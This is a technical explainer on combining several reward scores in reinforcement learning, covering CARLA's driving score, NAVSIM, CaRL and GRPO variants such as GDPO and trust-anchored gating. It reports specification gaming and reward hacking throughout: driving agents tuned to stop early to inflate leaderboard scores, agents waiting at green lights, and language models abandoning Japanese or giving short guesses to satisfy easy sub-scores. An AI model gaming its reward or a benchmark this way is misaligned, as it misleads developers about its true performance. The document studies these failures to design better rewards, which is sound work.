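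*It's a matter of timescale* recommends combining scores at each step when it matters which scores occur together. For example, a robot can safely move fast in an empty corridor and slowly beside a person, but moving fast beside a person is dangerous, and totals over the whole run would not show that it had happened. Totals suit goals that an agent can pursue at different times, such as cleaning in the morning and cooking in the afternoon.

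Rules on totals are also harder to learn. Many algorithms rely on the *Bellman equation*, which sets the value of a situation equal to the reward now plus the value of what comes next. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this sum no longer holds when the utility is non-linear. With a product of totals, an agent that has collected (5, 0) gains 5 from one more unit of the second score and nothing from one more unit of the first. The reverse is true after (0, 5), so the agent has to keep track of its totals to choose well.

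Some rules for combining rewards need only a little extra memory. In *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extend the Bellman equation to rules that a program can update one reward at a time. For the mean, the program stores the sum and the number of steps. They note that an early method for maximising the best reward in a run mistakenly swapped the maximum and the expectation. If an agent has two independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of earning 1, its expected best reward is 0.75. The swapped calculation takes the larger of the two expected rewards, which is 0.5, so it would wrongly prefer a policy that always earns 0.6.

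### The CARLA driving score

CARLA is an open-source driving simulator with a public leaderboard for automated drivers. Its main score, the driving score, is calculated at the end of a run. According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, the driving score for a route is the share of the route completed times a penalty factor. This factor starts at 1, and each infraction multiplies it by a number that depends on the type, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light.

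An infraction at the ninth kilometre therefore reduces the credit for the first eight as well. Suppose a car has a 10 km route and hits another vehicle once every 2 km. If we spread the collisions evenly along the road, its score after $d$ kilometres is

$$\frac{d}{10} \times 0.6^{\,d/2} .$$

The first factor grows at a steady rate while the second shrinks exponentially. The score peaks at about 0.14 when $d = 2 / \ln(1/0.6)$, or 3.9 km, compared with 0.08 for finishing the route. The peak comes after about two collisions regardless of route length, so finishing gives the highest score only if the expected number of collisions over the whole route is below about two.

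Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, derived this incentive for the leaderboard's long routes. Completing a fraction $x$ of a route scores about $100\,x\,I^{xL}$, where $I$ is the average penalty factor per kilometre and $L$ is the route length. On a route of about 10.3 km, stopping early raises the score whenever $I$ is below 0.907. They estimated $I$ at 0.43 for their own model, so the best stopping point was 1.18 km. Because both inputs were estimates, they had the car stop after 1.5 km.

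The test used 20 validation routes, with scores out of 100. When the model kept driving, it completed an average of 68.5% of each route and scored 0.96. When the same model stopped early, it completed only 11.5% but scored 5.10, about five times as much.

Other entrants tuned the stopping point too. *SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which describes the winning entry in the 2024 CARLA challenge, reports official scores from 3.93 to 6.87 across four early-stopping thresholds. Zimmerlin and colleagues found that identical agents could differ by more than a point between submissions, so small gaps between thresholds mean little, but the full range here is almost three points. Renz and colleagues add that the problem arises only on long routes, and not on a benchmark with routes of about 150 metres.

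#### Averages hidden in the calculation

The formula for the best stopping point averages the number of infractions before applying a non-linear penalty. If collisions in the 10 km example happen independently and at random, at the same average rate (a Poisson process), some runs have few of them and keep a high score. The expected penalty factor after $d$ kilometres is then $e^{-0.2d}$, and the best stopping point moves from 3.9 to 5 km. Stopping there has an expected score of 0.18, against 0.14 for finishing, so stopping early still scores higher on average, but by a smaller margin than the formula gives.

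*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) shows how large this gap can get by simulating 10,000 drives through 90 difficult traffic scenarios. Each drive had an 84% chance of passing each scenario, and each failure multiplied the score by 0.65. The drives averaged about 14 infractions and a driving score of 0.6 out of 100, but a drive with exactly 14 infractions would score $0.65^{14}$, or 0.24 out of 100.

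Published averages hide the same effect. When Zimmerlin and colleagues' model drove on, its average completion was 68.5% and its average penalty factor was 0.04. These multiply to about 2.7, but its average driving score was 0.96. The model probably committed the most infractions on the routes where it got furthest.

#### The revised penalty

CARLA acknowledged that participants had learned to stop early and changed the penalty from March 2025, in version 2.1. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives the new factor as

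$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j} ,$$

where $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$ and $c_j$ is their weight, such as 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.7 for hitting a vehicle. CARLA's announcement calls the new penalty linear, but only the denominator is linear.

| Distance driven | Score under 2.0 | Score under 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 3.9 km | **0.14** | 0.16 |
| 6 km | 0.13 | 0.19 |
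| 10 km | 0.08 | **0.22** |

If collisions occur at a steady rate of one every 2 km, the 2.1 score after $d$ km is $(d/10)/(1 + 0.35d)$, which keeps rising with distance. The same holds for any steady rate of infractions, so finishing the route always scores higher than stopping early.

The steady rate matters, however. If a car has completed 90% of a route without an infraction and can foresee a collision in the last stretch, it scores 0.90 by stopping and 0.59 by finishing. The new formula also does less to deter further collisions once a car has driven badly. The first vehicle collision lowers the penalty factor by about 41%, close to the 40% under version 2.0, but the tenth lowers it by only 9%.

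Zimmerlin and colleagues had proposed a different fix, which multiplies the share of the route completed by the penalty factor per kilometre. At a given infraction rate, this score rises in proportion to distance.

### NAVSIM

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a driving benchmark that mixes a product with a weighted average. It takes a short planned trajectory and simulates it against recorded traffic. *PlanWAM* (2026) writes out the score as

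$$\text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{TTC} + 5\,\text{EP} + 2\,\text{C}}{12} .$$

The first two factors are penalties for causing a collision (NC) and for leaving the drivable area (DAC). The average covers time to collision (TTC), progress along the route (EP) and comfort (C). Comfort can therefore make up for slow progress, but neither comfort nor progress can make up for a crash that brings NC to zero.

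That veto applies to outcomes, but a planner has to choose before it knows the outcome. Suppose a car can stay put, which is safe and comfortable but makes no progress, and scores 7/12, or 0.58. It can also pull out, which scores 1 if all goes well and 0 if it crashes. Pulling out has the higher expected score whenever the chance of a crash is below 42%. Even with the veto, then, a likely enough good outcome can outweigh the chance of a crash when scores are averaged over outcomes. A developer who wants less risk has to limit the probability of a crash directly or give crashes a negative score.

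The second version adds penalty factors for driving direction and traffic lights. It also sets a sub-score to 1 if the human driver in the recording scored 0 on it, as *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) and *PlanWAM* describe. Without this filter, every plan could get a total score of zero in a scene where even the human broke a rule.

Version 2 also changes the order of operations. *FPD-Drive* (2026) explains that the second stage tests synthetic continuations of a scene. The benchmark averages the scores within each stage, then multiplies the two averages. A crash in one of ten otherwise perfect continuations therefore lowers the second-stage average to 0.9, while multiplying all ten scores would give zero. In version 1, *PlanWAM* notes that the benchmark scores each scene before averaging, so putting the average sub-scores into the formula may not reproduce the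 published total.

### CaRL: a product at every step

Jaeger and colleagues used a product for training, but applied it at each step. Their reward at time $t$ is

$$r_t = \text{RC}_t \times \prod p_t - T ,$$

where $\text{RC}_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car completes in that step. The factors $p_t$ fall below 1 while the car breaks a soft rule, such as the speed limit. A serious infraction ends the run, and $T$ subtracts one more point for a collision or a red light.

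Because the reward adds up over steps, a new infraction cannot wipe out credit the car has already earned. If the car drives cleanly for 90% of the route and then has a collision, it loses the remaining 10 points and the one-point penalty, leaving 89 of 100. The car gains by driving on as long as the expected further reward exceeds the expected penalties, so it no longer has an incentive to stop early. As Jaeger and colleagues intended, the best possible run is the same under this reward and under CARLA's driving score, but the two can rank imperfect runs differently.

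In a step-by-step product, the soft penalties have no effect when the car makes no progress, because they multiply zero. In nuPlan, another simulator, every run lasts 15 seconds, so if the car reaches the end of its route sooner, the product is zero for the rest of the run whatever the car does. Jaeger and colleagues therefore added a constant bonus for every moment that the car keeps going without a serious infraction.

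They compared their reward with that of Roach, an earlier driving agent whose reward adds terms for speed, position and orientation. They trained both with PPO, the algorithm GRPO is based on, and varied the mini-batch size (the number of samples used for each update). The table gives the CARLA driving score out of 100, averaged over five training runs, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
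|---|---|---|
| Roach (sum) | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL (product at each step) | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With the larger mini-batch, the agent trained on the summed reward got stuck at a policy that barely drove on many routes, because good scores for position and orientation made up for poor scores on speed. Jaeger and colleagues also saw Roach agents learn to wait at green lights. Unlike CaRL's reward, which gives a stationary car nothing, Roach's rewards a car for standing still at a red light, so waiting for the next red was an easy way to collect more.

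The experiment does not isolate the effect of multiplying. Roach's reward uses handwritten rules for the desired speed and position that CaRL's reward omits, and Jaeger and colleagues did not train an agent on a sum of CaRL's own terms. The scores at each reward's better mini-batch size, 34 and 38, are also close given the spread between runs.

CaRL's main advantage came from scale, because its reward kept working with large mini-batches. It scored 64 with 300 million training samples and a mini-batch of 16,384, while a similar model with 10 million samples scored 31. Roach scored 22 with its original settings, but it also had 10 million samples, so most of the 42-point gap between it and CaRL may come from CaRL's extra training rather than its reward.

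## How one score comes to dominate a sum during training

A weight sets how much a sub-score adds to the total. The sub-score's effect on learning also depends on how much it varies between responses to the same prompt, because GRPO compares those responses with each other. If all eight responses in a group are short and get the same brevity score, that score has no effect on which responses training reinforces, whatever its weight.

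One measure of a sub-score's influence is its share of the total's variance (the average squared distance from the mean). Suppose correctness and brevity are each scored 0 or 1, and one response in eight is correct while half are short. A score that a fraction $p$ of responses pass has a variance of $p(1-p)$, so correctness has a variance of 0.109 and brevity 0.25. If the two have equal weights and are uncorrelated, brevity accounts for 0.25 / 0.359, or about 70%, of the total's variance. If only one response in a hundred is correct, brevity accounts for 96%.

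Multiplying a score by a weight multiplies its variance by the square of that weight. In the first case, the developer would have to weight correctness about 1.5 times as heavily as brevity to give them equal influence. That ratio would soon be out of date, because both pass rates change during training.

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) derives the correlation between each sub-score and the GRPO advantage. For uncorrelated sub-scores and large groups, it equals the sub-score's standard deviation divided by the total's, which gives 0.83 for brevity and 0.55 for correctness in the example. A sub-score's high variance can also come from noise alone. In one test, an agent chose among 50 options using three scores that all depended on the same hidden quality but had very different amounts of random noise. Plain GRPO failed to learn the two less noisy scores, or learned them slowly.

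### When a small weight has no effect

Under GRPO, lowering the weight on brevity has no effect in a group where every response is wrong. Suppose correctness has a weight of 1 and four of eight responses are short. The table gives the advantages for two weights on brevity.

| Group | Response | Brevity weight 0.1 | Brevity weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correct response | Wrong, short | +1.00 | +1.00 |
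| | Wrong, long | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| One correct response | Correct, long | +2.62 | +1.89 |
| | Wrong, short | −0.24 | +0.38 |
| | Wrong, long | −0.56 | −1.13 |

In the first group, both weights give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. The smaller weight helps only in the second group, where it makes the advantage of short, wrong responses negative. The share of groups with no correct response is 34% if each response has a one-in-eight chance of being correct, and 92% if the chance is one in a hundred.

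Without the division by the standard deviation, the advantages in the first group would be ±0.05 and ±0.25, so the smaller weight would count for less. But a low-variance score can then lose nearly all its influence. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, using a correctness score from −3 to 3 and a format score of 0 or 1. With standard GRPO, 76% of the model's outputs had the correct format. Without the division, none did, probably because the format score was so small compared with the correctness score.

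### Counting the same thing twice

Sub-scores that rise and fall together have more influence as a pair than their separate weights suggest. The variance of a weighted sum is

$$\sum_i w_i^2 \sigma_i^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} w_i w_j \sigma_i \sigma_j \rho_{ij} ,$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of sub-score $i$ and $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between sub-scores $i$ and $j$. Suppose a developer gives correctness a weight of 1 and each of two format checks a weight of 0.3. If every response passes both checks or fails both, the reward in effect contains one format check with a weight of 0.6. Together the checks contribute twice the variance they would if they were uncorrelated.

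*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo et al., 2026) measured the overlap between scores in tool-calling experiments, standardising each score across the training batch before computing the weighted sum. Correlations between scores accounted for 34% of the sum's variance with two scores, 49% with three and 57% with four. Most of the overlap was deliberate, because a response got no credit for format or length unless its accuracy score was above zero.

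Overlap between the two formatting checks is a fault only if the developer meant 0.3 to be the importance of formatting as a whole. In that case, the developer should merge the checks or halve their weights. If 0.3 is the value of passing each check, a response that passes both correctly earns 0.6.

### Adaptive weights

In the mathematics experiments of Yuan and colleagues, accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090 while the total reward rose. The experiments used groups of eight responses. If every problem had been equally hard, the share of groups without a correct answer would have risen from 9% to 47%. Real problems differ in difficulty, so both shares were higher. Training has no correct answers to reinforce in those groups, so a score that is easier to raise can continue to dominate the total. Yuan and colleagues call this *shortcut lock-in*.

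Their remedy, adaptive multi-reward projection (AMRP), recalculates the weights during training. With the default settings, each sub-score gets a priority of approximately

$$U_i = \text{softplus}\big(5(\bar{\mu} - \mu_i)\big) \times \left(1 + \frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i}\right) \times \text{softplus}(-5\Delta_i) .$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the sub-score's recent average, $\bar{\mu}$ is the mean of those averages, and $\Delta_i$ is the latest change in $\mu_i$. The softplus function, $\ln(1 + e^x)$, is always positive and rises with $x$. The three factors are larger for scores that lag behind the others, vary a lot relative to their average, or have stopped improving. AMRP then rescales the priorities so that the weights average 1.

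Suppose three pass-or-fail scores have recently held steady, with accuracy averaging 0.258 and format and length each averaging 0.59. The formula gives accuracy a weight of about 2.1 and each of the others 0.46. A correct answer that fails on format and length then earns 2.1, while a wrong answer that passes both earns about 0.9. Under equal weights, the correct answer would earn 1 and the wrong answer 2.

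Reducing the weights on format and length by the same factor changes nothing in a group with no correct answer. AMRP must therefore have its effect in groups that contain a correct answer, by making sure that answer gets the highest total score.

The table gives results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, averaged over three sets of competition-style problems. The two middle methods are earlier adaptive rules that Yuan and colleagues used for comparison.

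| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
| More weight on fast-improving scores | 51.15 | 95.59 | 95.48 | **80.74** |
| More weight on low scores | 43.52 | 97.03 | 96.91 | 79.15 |
| AMRP | **60.72** | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |

The fixed-weight model has a higher mean across the three scores than the AMRP model (75.35 against 66.75), although it gets far fewer answers right. This mean is the original training objective divided by three, so fixed weights did better by the developers' own formula. Preferring the AMRP model requires a different standard, in which correct answers matter more than format and length. Yuan and colleagues attribute the AMRP model's lower format and length scores partly to long solutions that reached the response length limit before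 they were complete.

The case for adaptive weights is clearer in a second task, answering questions with citations. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AMRP raised correctness from 37.42 under fixed weights to 65.72, and citation quality from 81.00 to 85.39. Because the AMRP model is better on both scores, its weighted sum is higher under any positive weights, so the fixed-weight run ended with a worse result than it could have reached.

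In mathematics, a heavier fixed weight on accuracy might have had much of the same effect. Yuan and colleagues tried weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 each for format and length, which raised accuracy from 37.53 to 45.92. But with those weights, a wrong answer that passes both other checks earns 1.5, the same as a correct answer that fails them. They did not report a fixed weighting under which the correct answer earns more.

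The training algorithm also mattered. With equal fixed weights, accuracy was 54.34 under PPO, which estimates advantages with a separate model instead of by comparison within a group. It was 52.54 under GDPO, the method of Liu and colleagues. Switching from GRPO to either algorithm while keeping the fixed weights gained most of what adding AMRP gained under GRPO. Adding AMRP raised accuracy by a further 3.5 points under PPO and 4.7 under GDPO.

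### Normalising each score separately

Plain GRPO adds the sub-scores and then standardises the total. MO-GRPO, the method of Ichihara and colleagues, standardises each sub-score within the group first and adds the results. GDPO, which Liu and colleagues published four months later, does the same with weights:

$$A = \sum_i w_i \, \frac{s_i - \text{group mean of } s_i}{\text{group standard deviation of } s_i} .$$

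If all eight responses have the same value of $s_i$, that term is zero. GDPO then standardises $A$ again across the whole training batch, which contains many groups, so that adding more sub-scores doesn't make the updates larger.

If the $K$ sub-scores are uncorrelated and equally weighted, and the groups are large, each sub-score's correlation with the advantage is $1/\sqrt{K}$. For correctness and brevity, both correlations are therefore 0.71, instead of 0.55 for correctness and 0.83 for brevity.

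Normalising each score separately also distinguishes some responses with the same total. In the group with one correct, long response and four short, wrong ones, all five have a total of 1 under equal weights. Plain GRPO gives each an advantage of +0.77. Before the batch step, GDPO gives the correct response +1.65 and the short, wrong ones +0.62, because passing a test that the other seven responses fail counts for more than passing one that half the group passes.

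Liu and colleagues illustrate the lost information with two responses and two pass-or-fail scores. Plain GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 whether the responses' totals are (0, 1), (0, 2) or (1, 2). GDPO doubles these advantages for (0, 2), where one response beats the other on both scores, but it still can't distinguish between responses in every case. If two of three responses pass only the first test and the third passes only the second, the two standardised scores cancel exactly and every advantage is zero, although Liu and colleagues claim the advantages are non-zero.

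Small weights also keep more of their intended effect under GDPO. In a group with no correct response, a brevity weight of 0.1 gives values of ±0.1 before the batch step, and a weight of 0.5 gives ±0.5. The batch step divides every group's values by the same number, so the smaller values stay small compared with those in groups that contain a correct response. If no group in the batch contains one, the size of the weight again makes no difference.

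#### Translations in the wrong language

Ichihara and colleagues trained small models to translate English into easy-to-read Japanese, with one score for translation quality and another for readability. The readability score varied more, and under plain GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One answer in simple English scored 0.99 for readability.

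The same thing happened with Chinese. The share of outputs that were not in Chinese was 14.7% before training, 68.7% after plain GRPO and 5.6% after MO-GRPO. GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training, rated the MO-GRPO model above the untrained model 71.7% of the time, and the GRPO model above the untrained model 33.2% of the time.

GRPO did almost as well as MO-GRPO once the readability score included a large penalty for text in the wrong language. Only 1.2% of its outputs were not in Chinese, and its win rate rose to 71.5%, against 74.0% for MO-GRPO. In the Japanese task, standardising the scores with fixed values from an older dataset also prevented the problem. A sensible scale for the scores may therefore matter more than standardising them within each group.

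Equal influence can also stop learning when two scores conflict. In a test of general instruction following, one score tended to favour long answers and the other rewarded answers close to a reference length. Training Llama with MO-GRPO barely changed either score. The first rose from 5.26 to 5.28 and the second stayed at 0.42. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome when both scores matter, but a developer who wanted better answers would see almost no improvement.

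#### How much GDPO helps

In Liu and colleagues' tool-calling experiments, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy over five runs with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. Their mathematics experiments rewarded correct answers and responses of at most 4,000 tokens. On hard AIME competition problems, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B scored 29.4% after GDPO and 23.1% after GRPO, compared with 29.8% before training. GDPO's main benefit was therefore cutting the share of overlong responses from 91.5% to 6.5% with little loss of accuracy.

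Other groups have found that GDPO's advantage over GRPO is less consistent. Olaleye and colleagues tested both on tool-calling prompts kept out of training. GDPO was more accurate with three scores (0.446 to 0.397) but slightly less accurate with two or four. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports that GDPO scored 1.3 points higher than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model but 0.7 points lower with a model twice that size.

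GDPO doesn't make weights a reliable way to set priorities either. Liu and colleagues cut the weight on the length score from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5 while training DeepSeek-R1-7B. The share of overlong AIME answers changed by no more than 1.3 percentage points under GRPO or GDPO, and it clearly rose only when the weight was cut to 0.25. One reason may be that shortening answers is much easier than solving more problems, so even a modest reward for brevity is enough to make the model write shorter answers.

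### Scores that are nearly mastered

Normalising each score separately can give too much influence to a score that the model has almost mastered. Suppose four responses in a group score 0.95 for brevity and the other four score 0.96. Standardising turns this trivial gap into advantages of −1 and +1. He et al. give a similar example in which random variation in a nearly mastered score reverses the order of two responses.

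Stage-aware dynamic weighting (SAW) makes each score's weight proportional to its standard deviation divided by its mean. If one response in eight is correct and half are short, the ratios are 2.65 for correctness and 1 for length, so correctness gets 73% of the weight. On a public tool-calling benchmark, SAW raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 points, depending on the model and the training algorithm (GRPO or GDPO).

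*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps GDPO's separate normalisation but multiplies each score's weight by $(1 - m)^\gamma$, where $m$ is the score's average on a scale from 0 to 1. With $\gamma = 0.75$ and equal starting weights, a correctness score averaging 0.2 gets nearly five times the weight of a brevity score averaging 0.9.

The table compares several methods on a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model, with rewards for correctness and brevity. It shows average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems, accuracy on AIME alone, and average length in tokens.

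| Method | Average accuracy | AIME accuracy | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47.8 | 50.0 | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2 | 8.3 | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6 | 22.2 | 487 |
| SAW | 47.4 | 25.6 | 855 |
| Wang, Chen and colleagues' method | 49.9 | 28.3 | 856 |

The method beat GRPO by almost 17 points at nearly the same length. But its lead over the untrained model is about as large as the variation between training runs, and every trained model lost a lot of accuracy on AIME, the hardest of the four sets. A separate comparison with GDPO covered three model and reward combinations on five sets of problems. The method was more accurate in 12 of the 15 cases but exceeded the length limit more often in 10.

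Wang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a low average score doesn't always mean the model can improve. Suppose a faulty judge rejects a third of good answers at random. Even if every answer is good, the score will average only about 0.67, and the method will keep giving it extra weight after the model has nothing left to learn from it.

### Correcting for correlation

In an example from *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026), one large-scale reward supplies 91.1% of the total's variance, so it largely determines the size of every advantage. *CorrGRPO* keeps the weighted sum and replaces only the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. The new divisor is the square root of the sum of all the correlations between scores, counting each score's correlation with itself as 1 and leaving out scores that don't vary. This changes the size of a group's advantages but not the order of the responses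 or the exchange rates between scores.

As a result, a score with a small weight keeps a small influence. In a group with no correct response, only brevity varies, so the divisor is 1. A brevity weight of 0.1 then gives advantages of ±0.05, and a weight of 0.5 gives ±0.25. In programming tests with a seven-billion-parameter model, Hu and colleagues report that an average of 51.5% of solutions across four benchmarks passed every test, compared with 48.9% for GDPO and 47.3% for GRPO.

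Olaleye and colleagues also transform the standardised scores so that they are uncorrelated before adding them. The transformed format score, for example, is roughly the part of the format score that the accuracy score doesn't predict. With three scores, training reward was 3.8% higher than with GDPO, and it was higher in all seven pairs of runs. Accuracy on new prompts was no better, at 0.438 against GDPO's 0.446, and with four scores it was about 0.03 lower.

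The transformation can also make training lower a score the developer wanted to raise. With two scores and weights $a > b$, the score with the smaller weight gets a negative effective weight when the correlation between the scores exceeds $2ab/(a^2 + b^2)$. For weights of 1.0 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.55. In a mathematics experiment with those weights, the accuracy and format scores had a correlation of about 0.98 early in training. The average format score then fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising, because the method gave the largest advantages to answers that were correct but unformatted.

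### Which score should matter most

Giving every score equal influence stops accidental differences in scale from setting priorities, but it is itself a choice of priorities. Ichihara and colleagues point out that this choice can be wrong when safety matters more than style, or when some reward models are less reliable than others. Suppose a developer adds one safety score and three style scores, all uncorrelated. If each score is normalised separately and given equal weight, style supplies three-quarters of the variance. Safety needs about 1.73 times the weight of each style score to supply half, and the developer cannot tell from training-batch statistics whether half is enough.

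Adaptive rules set weights according to how well the model is doing on each score, which may not match how much the developer cares about that score. In one of He and colleagues' tool-calling runs, correctness levelled off after about 25 to 30 steps while format was still improving. A rule that gives more weight to the less-learned score would then shift weight to format, even if the developer cared mainly about correctness. For this reason, SAW lets developers multiply its weights by fixed priorities, which they have to choose themselves.

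A weighted sum of correctness and brevity scores rewards a wrong answer for being short, whatever positive weights are used. Models can exploit this even when each score is normalised, so some developers give credit for brevity only when the answer is correct.

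## Making credit for one score conditional on another

A *gate* gives credit for one sub-score only when another meets a condition. Suppose a model answers mathematics problems, and each answer gets 1 or 0 for correctness and 1 or 0 for brevity. A developer who wants short answers, but not fewer correct ones, could give no reward for a wrong answer, half the reward for a long correct one and the full reward for a short correct one.

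| Answer | Average | Product | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, long | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wrong, short | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, long | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging gives a short wrong answer the same score as a long correct one. Multiplying gives both a score of zero, so a model that solves every problem at length scores no higher than one that solves none. With the gate, every correct answer gets some credit and wrong answers get none.

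A strict priority order, also called a *lexicographic* rule, compares answers on correctness first and uses brevity only to break ties. It ranks these four answers as the gate does, except that a short wrong answer beats a long wrong one. A weighted sum with more than half the weight on correctness gives the same order as the priority rule. Under GRPO, when every answer in a group is wrong, a priority order still reinforces the short ones, while the gate gives them all zero, so the group provides no learning signal.

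A *hard constraint* usually applies to an agent's average scores. For example, a developer might require at least 80% of an agent's answers to be correct, then choose the agent that gives short answers most often from those that meet this requirement.

| Agent | Correct | Short | Correct and short | Average gate reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 90% | 10% | 10% | 0.500 |
| X | 85% | 60% | 60% | **0.725** |
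| Y | 80% | 75% | 55% | 0.675 |
| Z | 65% | 100% | 65% | 0.650 |

Each rule picks a different agent. A priority order picks W, because no gain in brevity can make up for a 5-point loss in correctness. The gate picks X. The constraint picks Y, which has more short answers than X only because all its wrong answers are short. The constraint also doesn't reward further gains in accuracy once an agent reaches 80%. The average product is the share of answers that are both correct and short, so the product picks Z, which is wrong more than a third of the time.

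### Why training settles on the easier score

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) uses a small mathematical model to explain how an easy score can displace a hard one. For a single prompt, the policy can guess briefly, solve the problem at length, or do something that earns nothing. Guessing and solving have the same chance, $\eta$, of satisfying both scores. When they don't satisfy both, guessing earns only the brevity score, while solving earns only the correctness score with probability $\rho$ and nothing otherwise. The table gives the probabilities for $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$.

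| Outcome | Guess | Solve |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Correct only | 0 | 0.81 |
| Short only | 0.90 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.09 |

Suppose the rule $f$ treats the two scores alike, so that $f(1,0) = f(0,1)$. The cases in which both scores are satisfied cancel out, because they are equally common for both actions. In the other 90% of cases, guessing always satisfies one score, while solving fails to satisfy any score one time in ten. The expected reward for guessing is therefore higher by

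$$(1 - \eta)(1 - \rho)\big(f(1,0) - f(0,0)\big) ,$$

which is $0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.045$ when $f$ is the average. Guessing earns 0.55 and solving earns 0.505, although solving gives the right answer 91% of the time and guessing only 10%.

Li and colleagues prove that training then ends with guessing, whatever policy it starts from. Their theorem covers any rule that treats the scores alike, never lowers the reward when a score rises, and gives more reward for one satisfied score than for none. It assumes that $\eta$ and $\rho$ are below 1 and considers the average GRPO update, ignoring random variation in which responses each group contains. The proof uses the fact that a response's GRPO advantage never falls when its own reward rises. Guessing has the better distribution of rewards, so its average advantage is always higher than solving's.

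Guessing can take over late in training. In one calculation with the probabilities above, the policy initially solves 45% of the time and guesses 5% of the time. Solving becomes more common at first, but guessing then takes over and reaches 99% after about 10,000 updates. With $\eta = 0.8$, $\rho = 0.5$ and a different starting policy, this takes a million updates. The theorem therefore gives the end point of training, which a run of practical length may not reach.

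Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on what the developer wants. Li and colleagues' definition requires the policy with the highest composite score to be worse, by the true objective, than some policy with a lower composite score. If only correctness matters, guessing is reward hacking whenever $\rho$ is above zero. If the true objective is a weighted sum with weights $w_P$ on correctness and a smaller $w_A$ on brevity, guessing is reward hacking when $\rho w_P > w_A$. With true weights of 0.9 and 0.1, guessing scores 0.19 on the true objective and solving scores 0.83. But if the developer values brevity as much as correctness, guessing is the better choice in this example.

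### How the gate changes the incentive

Li and colleagues call their remedy *trust-anchored gating*. For a *primary* score $s_P$ and an *auxiliary* score $s_A$, the reward is

$$R = s_P \times \frac{1 + \lambda s_A}{1 + \lambda} ,$$

where a higher $\lambda$ gives the auxiliary score more influence. The gate in the first table has $\lambda = 1$. In the example, this gate leaves the expected reward for solving at 0.505 and cuts the reward for guessing from 0.55 to 0.10. A second theorem shows that training now ends with solving, for any positive $\lambda$ and any starting policy, as long as $\rho$ is above zero and $\eta$ is below 1.

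The formula is a product whose second factor cannot fall below $1/(1 + \lambda)$. At $\lambda = 0$ it rewards only correctness, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches the plain product.

The guarantee covers only pass-or-fail scores. If correctness is graded and $\lambda = 1$, a half-right short answer and a fully right long one both earn 0.5, so brevity can make up for errors again. A smaller $\lambda$ limits this. For example, if the judge marks correctness in steps of 0.25, any $\lambda$ below 1/3 ensures that a more correct answer always scores higher overall.

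Li and colleagues also propose a way to choose the primary score. They train a separate copy of the same model on each score alone for 300 steps, then measure how far each copy has moved from the original. To measure this, they sample text from the trained copy and average the logarithm of the ratio between each token's probability under the copy and its probability under the original. The score that moves the model least becomes primary. A bare guess is very unlike the original model's answers, so a copy that learns to guess moves a long way.

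On Qwen3-4B, the copy trained on brevity moved by 4.18 per token and the matching copy trained on correctness moved by 1.01. The correctness copy moved less in every setting, and the closest figures were 1.46 for brevity and 0.52 for correctness. The result depends on which model the text is sampled from, because text from the original model rarely contains the new behaviour. With text from the original, the figures were 0.15 for brevity and 0.68 for correctness, which would have made brevity the primary score.

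This method measures how unusual a behaviour is, not how much the developer cares about it. A model that already gave short guesses most of the time would change little when trained on brevity, so the method could make brevity the primary score. A developer who knows that correctness matters most can choose it directly and skip the extra training runs.

### Training for short answers

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct on hard mathematics problems for 500 steps, with a limit of 512 tokens per response. A response counted as correct if its final answer matched the known one, and as brief if it had fewer than 200 tokens. They tested the models on 1,498 new problems. In the table, pass@4 is the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of four attempts.

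| Training reward | 1.7B pass@4 | 4B pass@4 | 4B mean length | 4B correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.140 | 0.076 | 497 | 0.003 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 310 | 0.118 |
| Average | 0.138 | 0.220 | 9 | 0.207 |
| Sum with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.200 |
| Each score normalised separately (MO-GRPO) | 0.151 | 0.217 | 9 | 0.202 |
| Constraint on brevity | 0.140 | 0.222 | 9 | 0.206 |
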